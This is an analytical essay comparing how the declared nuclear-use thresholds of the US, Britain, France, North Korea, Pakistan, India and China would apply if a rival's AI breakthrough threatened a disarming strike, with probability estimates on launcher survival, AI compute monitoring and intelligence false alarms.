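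Macron kept the decision to use nuclear weapons, the planning and the definition of vital interests under sole French control, and said that the doctrine remained strictly defensive. In his view, a rigid guarantee to allies would lower the nuclear threshold and make France easier to predict. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes the speech as a clarification rather than a doctrinal revolution. The Egmont Institute's *Dissuasion avancée* finds the doctrine largely unchanged apart from two notable adjustments, on warheads and forward deterrence. *Time for Strategic Clarity*, the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' official account of the speech, states that the fundamental principles have not changed for more than sixty years.

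Some language in the speech is looser. Macron asked whether the survival of France's closest partners could be "put at risk" without affecting French vital interests, and a capability can put survival at risk without an attack. He also repeated that any situation affecting the vital interests of Britain or France affects those of both, so a breakthrough that exposed Britain's submarines would concern Paris even if French aircraft were safe. But he was explaining whose security matters to France, and what he said France would do is more conventional. The Catalan newspaper Ara's *Macron will increase France's nuclear arsenal and threatens to use it* quotes him as wanting no adversary to consider "an attack against France" without being certain of ruinous damage.

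### How much the ambiguity covers

Suppose that B has connected its AI to weapons and seems about to use them. Could A strike first under any of these texts?

There is a reasonable argument that a breakthrough alone could meet these thresholds. The American sentence permitting nuclear use names no triggering event, and the 2018 examples show that Washington regards its nuclear forces and warning systems as worth defending with nuclear weapons. It would be strange to threaten a nuclear response after those forces are destroyed but rule one out shortly before, when it might still save them. The United States has never adopted a no-first-use policy. Britain is deliberately vague about when it would act, and since many lawyers allow self-defence against an imminent attack, its formula does not clearly require a Prime Minister to wait for an attack to begin. A French President could interpret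 self-defence the same way.

The opposing argument rests on the wording around the ambiguity. In 2018 the Pentagon kept "some ambiguity" about what might lead to a nuclear "response", and a response normally follows something an enemy has done. The 2022 review describes deterring attacks, and British and French documents refer repeatedly to aggression. The British booklet says that Britain is ambiguous about the timing, manner and scale of nuclear use, but then continues "We do state clearly" and gives the self-defence formula, which makes self-defence the part of the policy that Britain says it has not left vague.

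For Britain and France, the second argument is stronger. It rules out nuclear use against a laboratory result or a written plan, and makes it very hard to argue that the text covers a deployed system. It does not rule out a strike on an enemy whose attack is plainly about to begin, because "self-defence" may stretch that far. The word "response" limits the American policy less, because a government can respond to a threat as well as to an attack, and because the word is missing from the sentence that permits nuclear use. The American wording therefore excludes very little by itself, and could fairly easily cover an imminent disarming strike.

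None of the three governments has ruled out using nuclear weapons because a rival has become able to disarm it, but none has stated that it might do so, so the case is not a declared threshold. B's leaders could read every published American text and find no warning that their AI project might bring a nuclear strike, only a phrase that a President could later say had covered it. In its factsheet on the 2022 policy, *Nuclear Strategy and Policy*, the US Department of Defense presents this uncertainty as an advantage, saying that the approach "complicates adversary decision making". The uncertainty may make B more cautious about deploying the system, but it is less likely to stop B's researchers, who have no stated limit to avoid.

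### Promises to non-nuclear states

The United States and Britain both give an assurance that they will not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that honour the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both attach a review clause to it. In 2018 the United States reserved the right to adjust its assurance as technologies for non-nuclear strategic attack developed and spread. After Britain revised its policy in 2021, its disarmament ambassador wrote in a post for the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 2021) that the assurances themselves "remain the same as before".

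Neither country's clause affects B, which is nuclear-armed, but both would matter if a non-nuclear state made the breakthrough. Britain could then withdraw its assurance from that state, leaving it without one, like B. Even then, Britain would consider using a nuclear weapon only in extreme circumstances of self-defence.

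## North Korea, Pakistan, India and China: from the widest wording to the narrowest

The American phrase "extreme circumstances" doesn't specify what might set off a nuclear response. North Korea names events that might, including some that would come before an attack. China, at the other end, promises not to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. Pakistan and India fall between North Korea and China. Israel has no declared threshold to assess.

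### Five conditions in a North Korean law

North Korea's parliament adopted a law on nuclear policy on 8 September 2022, replacing one from 2013. According to *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the American think tank CSIS, the old law provided for nuclear weapons to deter an attack by a nuclear state and to retaliate. Article 6 of the new law lists five cases in which North Korea can use them.

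| Case | What has to happen | Kind of clause |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | Somebody launches it, or North Korea judges that it is near | Attack and imminent-attack |
| Nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command organisation | The same | Attack and imminent-attack |
| "Fatal military attack" on important strategic targets | The same | Attack and imminent-attack |
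| Need to stop a war from spreading or dragging on, or to take the initiative in it | A war, or something close to one | None of the usual kinds, but it presupposes fighting |
| "Catastrophic crisis" for the existence of the state or the safety of the people | A situation that only nuclear weapons can answer | Threat clause |

Analysts disagree about how much North Korea's 2022 law changed its nuclear strategy. The Arms Control Association considered the strategy's central tenets unchanged since 2013, while CSIS called the law a remarkable departure. CSIS has the better argument in the case of a rival that has not yet attacked, because the law openly allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons if it judges that an attack is coming.

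The Korean verb in that wording, *rimbakhada*, is the ordinary word for being imminent, but English translations differ. Watanabe (2024), in *North Korea’s Doctrine of Nuclear Preemption*, quotes a clumsy translation about an attack that "drew near is judged". The Arms Control Association's version, "on the horizon", could describe something months away. Read as "imminent", the clause would cover B's preparations to strike, but not a system that B might be able to use next year.

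The law requires only a judgement that an attack is near, and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, makes the final decision. In *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, the South Korean defence analyst Lee Sangkyu describes North Korea's early-warning system as weak. Watanabe points out that for preemption to be realistic, North Korea would also have to track American forces in South Korea, Japan and Guam.

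A government that can't see its enemy's preparations may have to guess at them from what the enemy can do. If North Korea learned that B could find all its launchers and strike with almost no visible preparation, it might decide in a crisis that an attack was near without seeing any sign of one. The law would still require that an attack be coming, but the breakthrough would be most of the evidence that one was.

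Watanabe doubts that North Korea expects to preempt reliably, since nuclear weapons don't make an imminent attack easier to detect. On this view, North Korea aims to threaten to start a war with nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are too weak to make an ordinary invasion threat credible. Barannikova (2024) likewise argues that forecasts of North Korean behaviour should rest on its real strategy rather than on declaratory documents that serve as propaganda.

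### A catastrophic crisis without an attack

The clause on a catastrophic crisis mentions no attack and no enemy. Jun Bong-geun, a South Korean scholar and former presidential adviser, argues in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that it could cover a national crisis with internal political or economic causes. If a revolt or an economic collapse could meet the condition, a foreign system that left North Korea defenceless would seem to meet it more easily.

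Article 5 of the law makes this reading harder to defend, because its main principle is that nuclear weapons are a last resort against outside aggression and attack that seriously threaten the country. Neither Jun's internal crisis nor B's laboratory result involves outside aggression. But if the crisis clause covered only outside aggression, it would add little to the clauses on attacks, which suggests that the drafters wanted some room for cases they had not thought of.

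The clause also requires a situation in which North Korea has no choice but to respond with nuclear weapons. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the country has roughly 60 to 100 weapons and can produce material for another 7 to 18 a year. After a result in B's laboratory, North Korea would have other choices, because it could spread those weapons over more launchers or hide them better while B was still turning the result into a military option.

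Once B has deployed the system and demanded, say, that Kim give up power, North Korea could claim that its existence was in danger and that nothing short of nuclear use would help. It would have to stretch the last-resort principle, because a demand is not an attack, but the crisis clause would fit quite well. No other wording published by a nuclear-armed state comes as close to covering a capability, though even this clause does not cover one that has just appeared in a laboratory.

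The wartime clause is less useful to North Korea here. The Korean text limits "taking the initiative in war" to *yusasi*, an emergency or wartime contingency, although the phrase alone sounds like permission to start a war. Pyongyang might argue that the Korean War never formally ended, since no peace treaty followed the 1953 armistice. But if that were enough, the condition would have been partly satisfied on the day the law passed, and the other four cases would hardly be necessary.

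### An American submarine in Busan

In July 2023 an American submarine armed with nuclear missiles visited the South Korean port of Busan. Two days later North Korea's defence minister, Kang Sun Nam, warned through the state news agency, KCNA (2023), that the increasingly visible deployment of such submarines and other strategic weapons "may fall under the conditions of the use of nuclear weapons" in the 2022 law.

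This is the clearest case of a serving minister in a nuclear-armed state suggesting that a rival could meet an existing threshold without attacking. It deserves more weight than Medvedev's article because Kang spoke as defence minister and cited the law directly.

Kang's statement still falls short of B's case. He said "may", and then described the law as allowing action when a nuclear attack has begun or seems imminent. He was therefore treating the submarine's arrival as a possible sign of an attack, not as a sufficient reason by itself for nuclear use.

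Kim himself used looser language that December. After testing an intercontinental missile, he said North Korea would not hesitate to launch a nuclear attack if an enemy provoked it with strategic weapons, according to Reuters' *Explainer-How could North Korea use its nuclear weapons?* (2023). "Provoke" could cover an exercise or a port visit. But American strategic weapons had appeared around the peninsula repeatedly that year, so either Kim did not regard them as provocation or he did not mean the condition literally.

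### Decapitation and the 2026 constitution

South Korea has openly planned for years to do part of what B's AI would make easier. Its "Kill Chain" plan calls for precision strikes on North Korean launchers when a nuclear attack seems imminent, and a companion plan for massive punishment and retaliation targets North Korea's leaders.

North Korea responded by threatening retaliation that would not depend on Kim's survival. Under Article 3 of its 2022 law, if an attack places the command system in danger, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. The clause requires an attack, but it is easy to meet because the attack only has to endanger the system and the law does not limit the means. Malware in a launch network might be enough, but B's ability to write such malware would not be.

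News reports have made the automatic-strike provision sound both wider and newer than it is. In 2022 the defence news site SpaceWar applied the law's wording about an automatic response to a "preventive nuclear strike" against a country posing an imminent threat. In the law, that wording applies to attacks that endanger the command system. In May 2026 Fox News reported the automatic strike as an updated policy, but the passage it quoted is nearly identical to the 2022 law.

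The constitution did change in 2026. The new Article 89, which appears in English in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim. It also lets him delegate authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation. The institute considers this North Korea's first mention of delegation. *Quick Take* (2026), from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, argues that the provision probably only makes public an existing arrangement. It bases this partly on the 2022 law, which provided for one.

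38 North's account is plausible as a description of North Korean practice, but it reads too much into the 2022 law, because Article 3 prescribes a strike without naming anyone who may order it in Kim's place. Lee warned at the time against reading delegation into the article and compared the arrangement to Perimeter, a Russian system that sends launch orders to surviving missiles after an attack on the leadership.

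North Korea put the revised constitution online in November 2026. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) lists Kim's wider authority over nuclear forces among the main changes, but no new condition for using them, so the five cases in the 2022 law still appear to apply. For years, North Korea's rivals have had open plans to destroy its launchers and kill its leaders. It has responded by trying to ensure that it could retaliate after such an attack, and has not declared that the plans alone justify nuclear use.

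### Pakistan's four thresholds

Pakistan has never issued a formal nuclear doctrine. The usual substitute is an interview that General Khalid Kidwai gave to two Italian physicists, who published their report in January 2002. At the time, Kidwai headed the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's arsenal. He said the weapons were aimed only at India and described four situations in which Pakistan would use them if deterrence failed.

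Two of these thresholds require India to attack Pakistan and either take a large part of its territory or destroy a large part of its army or air force. Kidwai gave no figure for "large", so Pakistan's leaders would decide when India had met either threshold. If India used an AI system to find Pakistan's mobile missiles and then destroyed them, Pakistan could reasonably count that towards the military threshold. Finding the missiles without destroying them would not meet it, because Pakistan's forces would still be intact.

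The domestic threshold applies if India pushes Pakistan into political destabilisation or stirs up large-scale subversion there. India could do that without a military attack, for instance by flooding Pakistan with AI-written propaganda during a period of unrest, but it would have to act, and the result would have to be visible inside Pakistan. The economic threshold is similar. A naval blockade or the diversion of the Indus could strangle Pakistan without an invasion, but India would still have to take one of those steps.

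An Indian breakthrough alone therefore meets none of Kidwai's four thresholds. If B were another state, they would not cover even an attack by B, though Pakistan would presumably want to respond to one.

Kidwai's list may be incomplete. He gave it in an interview nearly 25 years ago, and Pakistan has since adopted what it calls full-spectrum deterrence, which includes short-range nuclear missiles meant to stop an Indian ground offensive. In 2024 Kidwai publicly stressed that Pakistan does not have a no-first-use policy. We can therefore be less confident that a case missing from his list falls outside Pakistan's threshold than we can be about a case missing from Russia's list and Russia's threshold.

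Pakistani strategists worry about a rival's new capabilities. In a Pakistani journal, Aqeel Akhtar argues that technological disruption, the collapse of American-Russian arms control and the growing number of competing powers have severely reduced both the survivability of second-strike forces and the time available for decisions. He uses South Asia as his main example and blames India's build-up for much of the danger there. His argument explains why Pakistan might want to act early, but it is an academic's argument, and Pakistan has not turned it into a condition for nuclear use.

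Official rhetoric is a poor guide to what such a condition might be. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood, who was an Indian diplomat for decades, writes that India and Pakistan often try to raise each other's perception of risk through "rhetorical noise" rather than by raising set alert levels. If he is right, a Pakistani warning after an Indian breakthrough might be very weak evidence that Pakistan had changed its threshold.

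### India's promise only to retaliate

India published a summary of its nuclear doctrine in a short government press release in January 2003. Under the doctrine, India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, though it keeps the option of nuclear retaliation after a major biological or chemical attack. Only civilian leaders can authorise the retaliation, which the doctrine describes as "massive".

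Both conditions require an attack. If China developed an AI that could find India's missile submarines, India's doctrine would not permit a nuclear response. It still would not permit one if China then sank the submarines with conventional torpedoes, even though India would have lost part of its deterrent. The Indian text is much narrower on this point than the Russian one, which covers interference with the forces needed for retaliation, whatever weapon the attacker uses.

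India's doctrine has no clause about threats that could be read to cover a capability. The debate in India is about a later point, when a Pakistani nuclear launch seems imminent. In his 2016 book *Choices*, Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, described a grey area in which India might find it useful to strike first against a nuclear state that had declared it would certainly use its weapons, if India were certain that the launch was imminent.

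Vipin Narang, a political scientist then at MIT, drew attention to this passage in 2017 and argued that India might be moving towards a preemptive strike on Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. His argument starts with Pakistan using a short-range missile against an Indian armoured column. India has promised massive retaliation, but if it attacks Pakistani cities, Pakistan can destroy Indian cities with its remaining weapons, so India's threat may not be believable. If India expected Pakistan to use more weapons after the first, it would have a strong reason to destroy as many as possible before any were launched.

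An Indian strike on a missile that Pakistan is still preparing to fire would not be "retaliation against a nuclear attack", because no attack would have happened yet. Defenders of such a strike could say that it respects the spirit of no first use, because Pakistan would already have decided to go first. But Pakistan might be raising its readiness only to frighten India into stopping an offensive, in which case India's strike would start the nuclear war it was meant to limit.

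Menon was describing a possibility, not announcing a policy, and several Indian strategists thought Narang had read too much into the passage. They also objected that India would have to find nearly all of Pakistan's mobile launchers at once, and probably could not. Christopher Clary and Narang replied in 2019 that India was acquiring surveillance systems, accurate missiles and missile defences beyond what it needed to retaliate against cities.

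An Indian AI breakthrough would remove much of the practical objection. Pakistan would then be in State A's position, facing a rival whose doctrine forbids a first strike but whose former officials have discussed one. The Stimson Center's *Back to Basics* argues that India should reject nuclear warfighting and refuse to compete with China and Pakistan in weapons for attacking nuclear forces. It adds that all three countries have, or nearly have, a second strike secure enough for credible deterrence. B's AI would remove that security.

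In August 2019 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that India had strictly adhered to no first use but that what happened in future would depend on the circumstances. His remark is rather like an informal review clause. Even the argument for a preemptive strike depends on an imminent nuclear launch, so neither Singh's remark nor Menon's grey area makes a rival's capability breakthrough a reason for nuclear use.

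### China's unconditional pledge

After its first nuclear test in October 1964, China declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". *The Kim Jong Un Regime and the Future Security Environment*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, quotes this English text. China repeated the commitment in a November 2025 white paper on arms control.

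China's pledge permits nuclear use only after someone else has used nuclear weapons. Unlike India's, it has no exception for biological and chemical attacks. It also has no clause about the survival of the state and no list of vital interests. Under this wording, China could not use nuclear weapons even if B deployed its system, prepared to strike, or destroyed Chinese missiles with conventional weapons.

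China's no-first-use pledge is demanding for a country worried about losing its nuclear forces in an attack. In 2022 the Carnegie Endowment attributed China's rapid nuclear modernisation mainly to competition with the United States, which has long planned for the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. American conventional missiles have also become accurate enough to threaten some of those forces. If a conventional attack could destroy enough of China's nuclear weapons, the pledge would prevent China from using them before they were lost.

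### Non-nuclear attacks on China's nuclear forces

Chinese experts have argued about this problem for at least two decades. In 2005 Shen Dingli, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, found it inconceivable that China would let precision conventional weapons destroy its nuclear arsenal before using it, at least if China was already losing a war over Taiwan. The same year Major General Zhu Chenghu told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States fired missiles at targets on Chinese territory. The government called Zhu's remarks his personal views and reaffirmed its no-first-use pledge.

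One way to keep the pledge and still respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces is to redefine "first use". On this argument, first use depends on the target rather than the weapon, so anyone who attacks a nuclear arsenal has crossed the nuclear threshold, and a Chinese nuclear response would come second. The Chinese text gives this little support, because China promises not to be the first to *use* nuclear weapons, and an attacker that fires conventional missiles at a nuclear base has not used any.

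A 2004 internal textbook for China's missile forces seems to go further, though it is not declaratory policy. It discusses lowering the "nuclear deterrence threshold" in a conventional war, including when an enemy threatens to attack nuclear facilities. Some foreign analysts took this as a plan for first use. Others, including Taylor Fravel and Fiona Cunningham, read it as advice about signalling, such as issuing warnings or raising readiness to discourage the attack. The second reading fits the word "deterrence" better.

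China's 2013 defence white paper omitted the pledge, leading some foreign analysts to wonder whether China was preparing to qualify it. Yao Yunzhu, a major general at the Academy of Military Science, replied that the policy had not changed, but acknowledged that American missile defences and conventional strike weapons had prompted some in China to question it. The next white paper, in 2015, restored the pledge. Chinese officials had therefore heard the case for an exception covering attacks on nuclear forces when the government chose to publish the pledge without one.

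Even the exception these experts debated would require an attack. Nobody in the cases above proposed using nuclear weapons in response to another country becoming able to find China's missiles.

### Launch on warning

China could also respond to a disarming threat by adopting launch on warning. Satellites and radars would detect incoming nuclear missiles, and China would fire its own before the enemy's warheads landed. A missile from the continental United States takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so Chinese leaders would have to confirm the attack and order the launch within that time. If they succeeded, the attacker's knowledge of where the launchers were would matter much less, because the missiles would already have left.

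The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Academy of Military Science, presents launching after an enemy's nuclear launch, but before its weapons land, as consistent with no first use. This is reasonable, because an enemy that has launched nuclear weapons has already used them, just as someone who fires a gun has used it before the bullet lands. China's 2015 white paper set a goal of improving strategic early warning and rapid reaction, and the US Defense Department has since reported that China is working towards what it calls an early warning counterstrike.

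China could therefore respond to B's breakthrough by preparing to fire more quickly, without changing its threshold. It would still depend on reading the warning correctly, and a radar track does not show whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If B launched conventional missiles at Chinese silos and China fired nuclear ones in reply, China would have broken its pledge while believing it had kept it.

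Launch on warning also does little against the other attacks that B's AI might guide. Small drones released near mobile launchers would give no half-hour warning, and malware might disable the warning system. Conventional weapons could sink China's submarines one at a time, with no missiles for radar to detect. In each case the pledge would still forbid China to use its nuclear weapons, however few it expected to have left.

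## Judging whether a capability is decisive and how near its use is

Under China's and India's wording, the quality of B's AI makes no difference, because both countries promise to wait for a particular kind of attack. It matters much more under a doctrine that could allow nuclear use in response to a threat or an imminent attack. A leader invoking such a doctrine has to believe that B's system could take away A's ability to retaliate, and usually also that B is close to using it. Either belief can be wrong, so an analyst should check them separately.

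### What B would have to do

To disarm A, B needs some combination of four abilities: finding A's hidden forces, destroying them at nearly the same moment, silencing A's command, and intercepting the missiles that A still launches. B does not have to do all four perfectly. Disrupting A's command for an hour, for example, would give B more time to hunt for launchers it had missed. Pimpale adds two obstacles: A might launch on warning before B's weapons arrive, and B's leaders might be unwilling to use nuclear weapons at all.

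A breakthrough may help with only one or two of these tasks, and some are much easier for A to notice than others.

| Task | What B needs | What A might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden forces | Good data and the means to interpret it | New satellites or undersea sensors, but very little if B only gets better at analysing data it already has |
| Destroying them together | Enough accurate weapons, and crews who have practised | Production, deployments and exercises |
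| Silencing command | Access to A's networks, or the means to destroy them | An intrusion, if A's defenders detect it |
| Intercepting survivors | Large numbers of interceptors and sensors | Years of construction and testing |

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says that if a state filled the oceans with sensors, its rivals would see the physical change and have time to react. A sudden leap in a state's ability to process intelligence might stay invisible. So the breakthrough most likely to surprise A would mainly help B find A's forces, and it would be decisive only if B could already do most of the other things required.

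The same laboratory result could therefore be more dangerous in one country than in another. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, notes that China has only about 600 warheads, which limits how many it could fire across large areas of ocean to be sure of destroying submarines. The United States has thousands, and has planned for decades how it would attack an opponent's nuclear forces. The main thing it lacks might be better information about where those forces are.

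### The arithmetic of 200 launchers

Suppose A has 200 launchers with one missile each, and B has a chance p of destroying each launcher. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, 200 × (1 − p) launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is p^200.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | About 1 in 28,500 |
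| 99% | 2 | About 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | About 82% |
| 99.995% | 0.01 | About 99% |

A success rate of 95 per cent, impressive in most military operations, would leave A with about ten missiles. At 99 per cent, B would still have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 200 launchers, and about a 5 per cent chance of leaving five or more. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, B would need a failure rate of no more than one launcher in 20,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was that low would take roughly 60,000 realistic trials without a failure.

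The probability p depends on every step of the attack, and B's AI improves only part of it. Suppose the AI locates each launcher correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, but B's weapons work only 95 per cent of the time. With one weapon per launcher, p is 0.999 × 0.95, or about 94.9 per cent, so about ten of the 200 launchers survive. If B uses two weapons per launcher and the weapons fail independently, p rises to about 99.65 per cent, and B has roughly an even chance of destroying all 200.

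Missile defence can considerably raise B's chance of stopping every missile. Suppose B destroys 99 per cent of the launchers and its interceptors stop 80 per cent of the surviving missiles. The chance that a given missile gets through falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the chance that none of the 200 gets through rises from 13 per cent to about 67 per cent. This assumes that A's missiles carry no decoys and that A has no submarines.

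A cannot tell from these numbers how many surviving missiles would be enough to deter B. Winter-Levy writes that nuclear strategists have long disagreed about this. The classic view is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Whether a capability is decisive therefore depends partly on how much damage B's leaders would accept, and A cannot learn that by studying B's AI.

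### When launchers fail together

The assumption of independence may be badly wrong. A's launchers may rely on the same software, communication links or launch procedures, so one flaw in the command network could stop many of them from firing, even if A had hidden them well.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that B has found a flaw that disables all 200 launchers. If it hasn't, it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, as before. The average number of launchers that can still fire falls only from ten to nine, but the chance that none can fire rises from about one in 28,500 to about 10 per cent. An analyst who looked only at the average would miss most of the danger.

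Shared flaws can also ruin B's attack. Suppose B's AI finds every launcher 99 times out of 100, but in the remaining case misses 20 because A has hidden them in a way the system has never seen. On average only 0.2 launchers survive, the same as if each attack independently succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. But B has a 99 per cent chance of complete success and a 1 per cent chance of facing 20 missiles. B would struggle to rule out the bad case because it has not discovered the flaw that would cause it.

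Silencing a launcher also leaves it intact. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects disabling command networks to work only temporarily, so B would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some states have also prepared for their nuclear forces losing contact with leaders. British missile submarines carry a letter in which the Prime Minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and Russia has reportedly kept its Perimeter system.

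States also build in redundancy. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, according to Lalwani, so one flaw would probably not disable all of it. But systems that look separate can share a supplier or a piece of software. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, and the hardest to assess.

### Whether AI could make a disarming strike practical

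Pimpale's case that AI could make a disarming strike affordable depends on how much each side must spend to counter the other's latest purchase. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, the defender has the advantage. A could respond by building more launchers, but each might cost A more than B would pay to counter it.

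Pimpale's argument needs costs to fall about tenfold. By his figures, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending at the two American rocket companies he examines, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI eliminated all of that spending, total costs would fall only two- or threefold, so production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale replies that production also involves a lot of office work, and that many components are expensive because of design and testing rather than materials. That makes a tenfold fall possible, but it is far from a safe forecast for the mid-2030s.

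Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could make a disarming strike reliable. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right together, and B could never test the whole plan. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day, whereas a disarming strike happens once. Fearon concludes that B could not reliably estimate its chance of success. B would have to guess the p in the arithmetic above, and a small error could mean several destroyed cities.

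Winter-Levy makes a similar point about cyberattacks. B cannot test its malware on A's real command network, because A might mistake the test for the start of a war. B would have to practise on a model of the network, which would be only as accurate as B's knowledge of the real one, and A keeps those details closely guarded.

The sceptics also expect A to respond. It can build decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and disconnect more of its command system from outside networks, and some of these measures don't require advanced AI. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, adds that AI will help states hide and deceive as well as search. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon, since Russia is developing a nuclear-armed torpedo that can travel long distances under water.

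Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are undecided about whether AGI would be decisive. They note that nuclear weapons use fairly old technology and that nobody can hack them directly, but think AI might be able to attack the systems that transmit launch orders. A threatened state could set up an automatic response or let more people order a launch, but either would increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

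Time matters to both sides of the argument. Winter-Levy considers it crucial to compare how fast AI gives one state an advantage with how fast its rival adapts. He and Lalwani expect armed forces to adopt AI slowly. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, partly support this, reporting that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. But they also report that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Finding hidden launchers is largely intelligence analysis, so slow adoption in nuclear operations should reassure A only a little about that task.

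*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk. Nuclear weapons would then mainly give the weaker state time to protect its forces, and that time would help only a state with advanced AI of its own. On this reasoning, China would probably keep its deterrent, Russia's would be at greater risk because Russia can barely compete in AI, and the smaller nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm. If so, North Korea, which has the widest declared threshold, is also among the states that a breakthrough would threaten most.

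The sceptics have the better case about a deliberate strike in peacetime, because a leader would have to risk the country on an untested plan. Their case is weaker in a severe crisis, when B's leaders may expect a nuclear war anyway and settle for destroying most of A's weapons. But even in Pimpale's scenario, disarming a nuclear power takes more than a laboratory result. B would need large new fleets of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, which would take time to build and be hard to hide.

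### What outsiders can see of AI progress

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the American monopoly had ended until they saw more evidence. Rehman uses this history to show how much harder AI will be to monitor, since nobody expects a new AI system to leave anything like fallout. He also mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models shocked many people in the United States.

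Outsiders often judge AI progress by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. In December 2026 the leading American AI company Anthropic disclosed that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

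This should worry a state in A's position, because its rival achieved the same capability with less computing power than A had assumed. If A watches for enormous data centres, it could miss a project that achieves the same result in a smaller one. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply there points out that Anthropic said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more.

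Even an accurate total can mislead. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that a calculation used to train a model to reason can improve it far more than one used in its initial training, so two models with the same total could differ greatly in ability. Spending is easier to see but is an even weaker guide to results. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but a rival that knew this figure still wouldn't know what Anthropic had built with the money.

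A company's public models can also lag behind its private ones, so anyone judging the company by its products may underestimate it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, charts how well successive models compress text, a standard measure of progress in the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that AI companies rarely share such data. The chart included three unreleased models. The newest, from November, scored well above Anthropic's best public model on general ability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

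Assessors may disagree even with better access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share is below 50 per cent after accounting for the extra computing power the company gave its researchers.

An AI system's general ability is easier to measure than its ability to find A's launchers, which is what A would need to know about B's system. Measuring how well a model compresses text won't reveal this. The answer depends on secret military data and on how well A hides its forces in a war. B can only estimate it, so even a spy with full access to B's laboratory could give A only that estimate.

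### Evidence, false alarms and bluffs

Satellites or radars can detect the launches and border crossings for which Russia requires "reliable data", because these are events at a particular time and place. Whether a capability is disarming, however, is a judgement about how it would perform in a war that has not happened. Good evidence might include test results, plans that rely on the system, or exercises with the assigned weapons. Even together, these would show only that B has an option, not that it is about to attack.

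Suppose A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B's system works. If it does, A sees a 40 per cent chance that B has connected it to weapons, and if B has done that, a 5 per cent chance that B is now preparing to strike. The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 1.4 per cent. Someone who had just read an alarming report about whether the system works could easily forget how much the other two conditions matter.

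False alarms are a particular problem because real disarming capabilities are so rare. Suppose that in any given year there is a 2 per cent chance that B really has one. A's intelligence service would raise the alarm in 90 per cent of the years when the danger was real and, by mistake, in 10 per cent of the years when it was not. Most alarms would then be false:

0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 (true alarms)

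0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098 (false alarms)

0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098) ≈ 16 per cent

A second source of the same quality would raise the figure to about 62 per cent if it agreed with the first, but only if the two were independent. Two reports about a secret AI project may both come from one boastful engineer or one stolen document.

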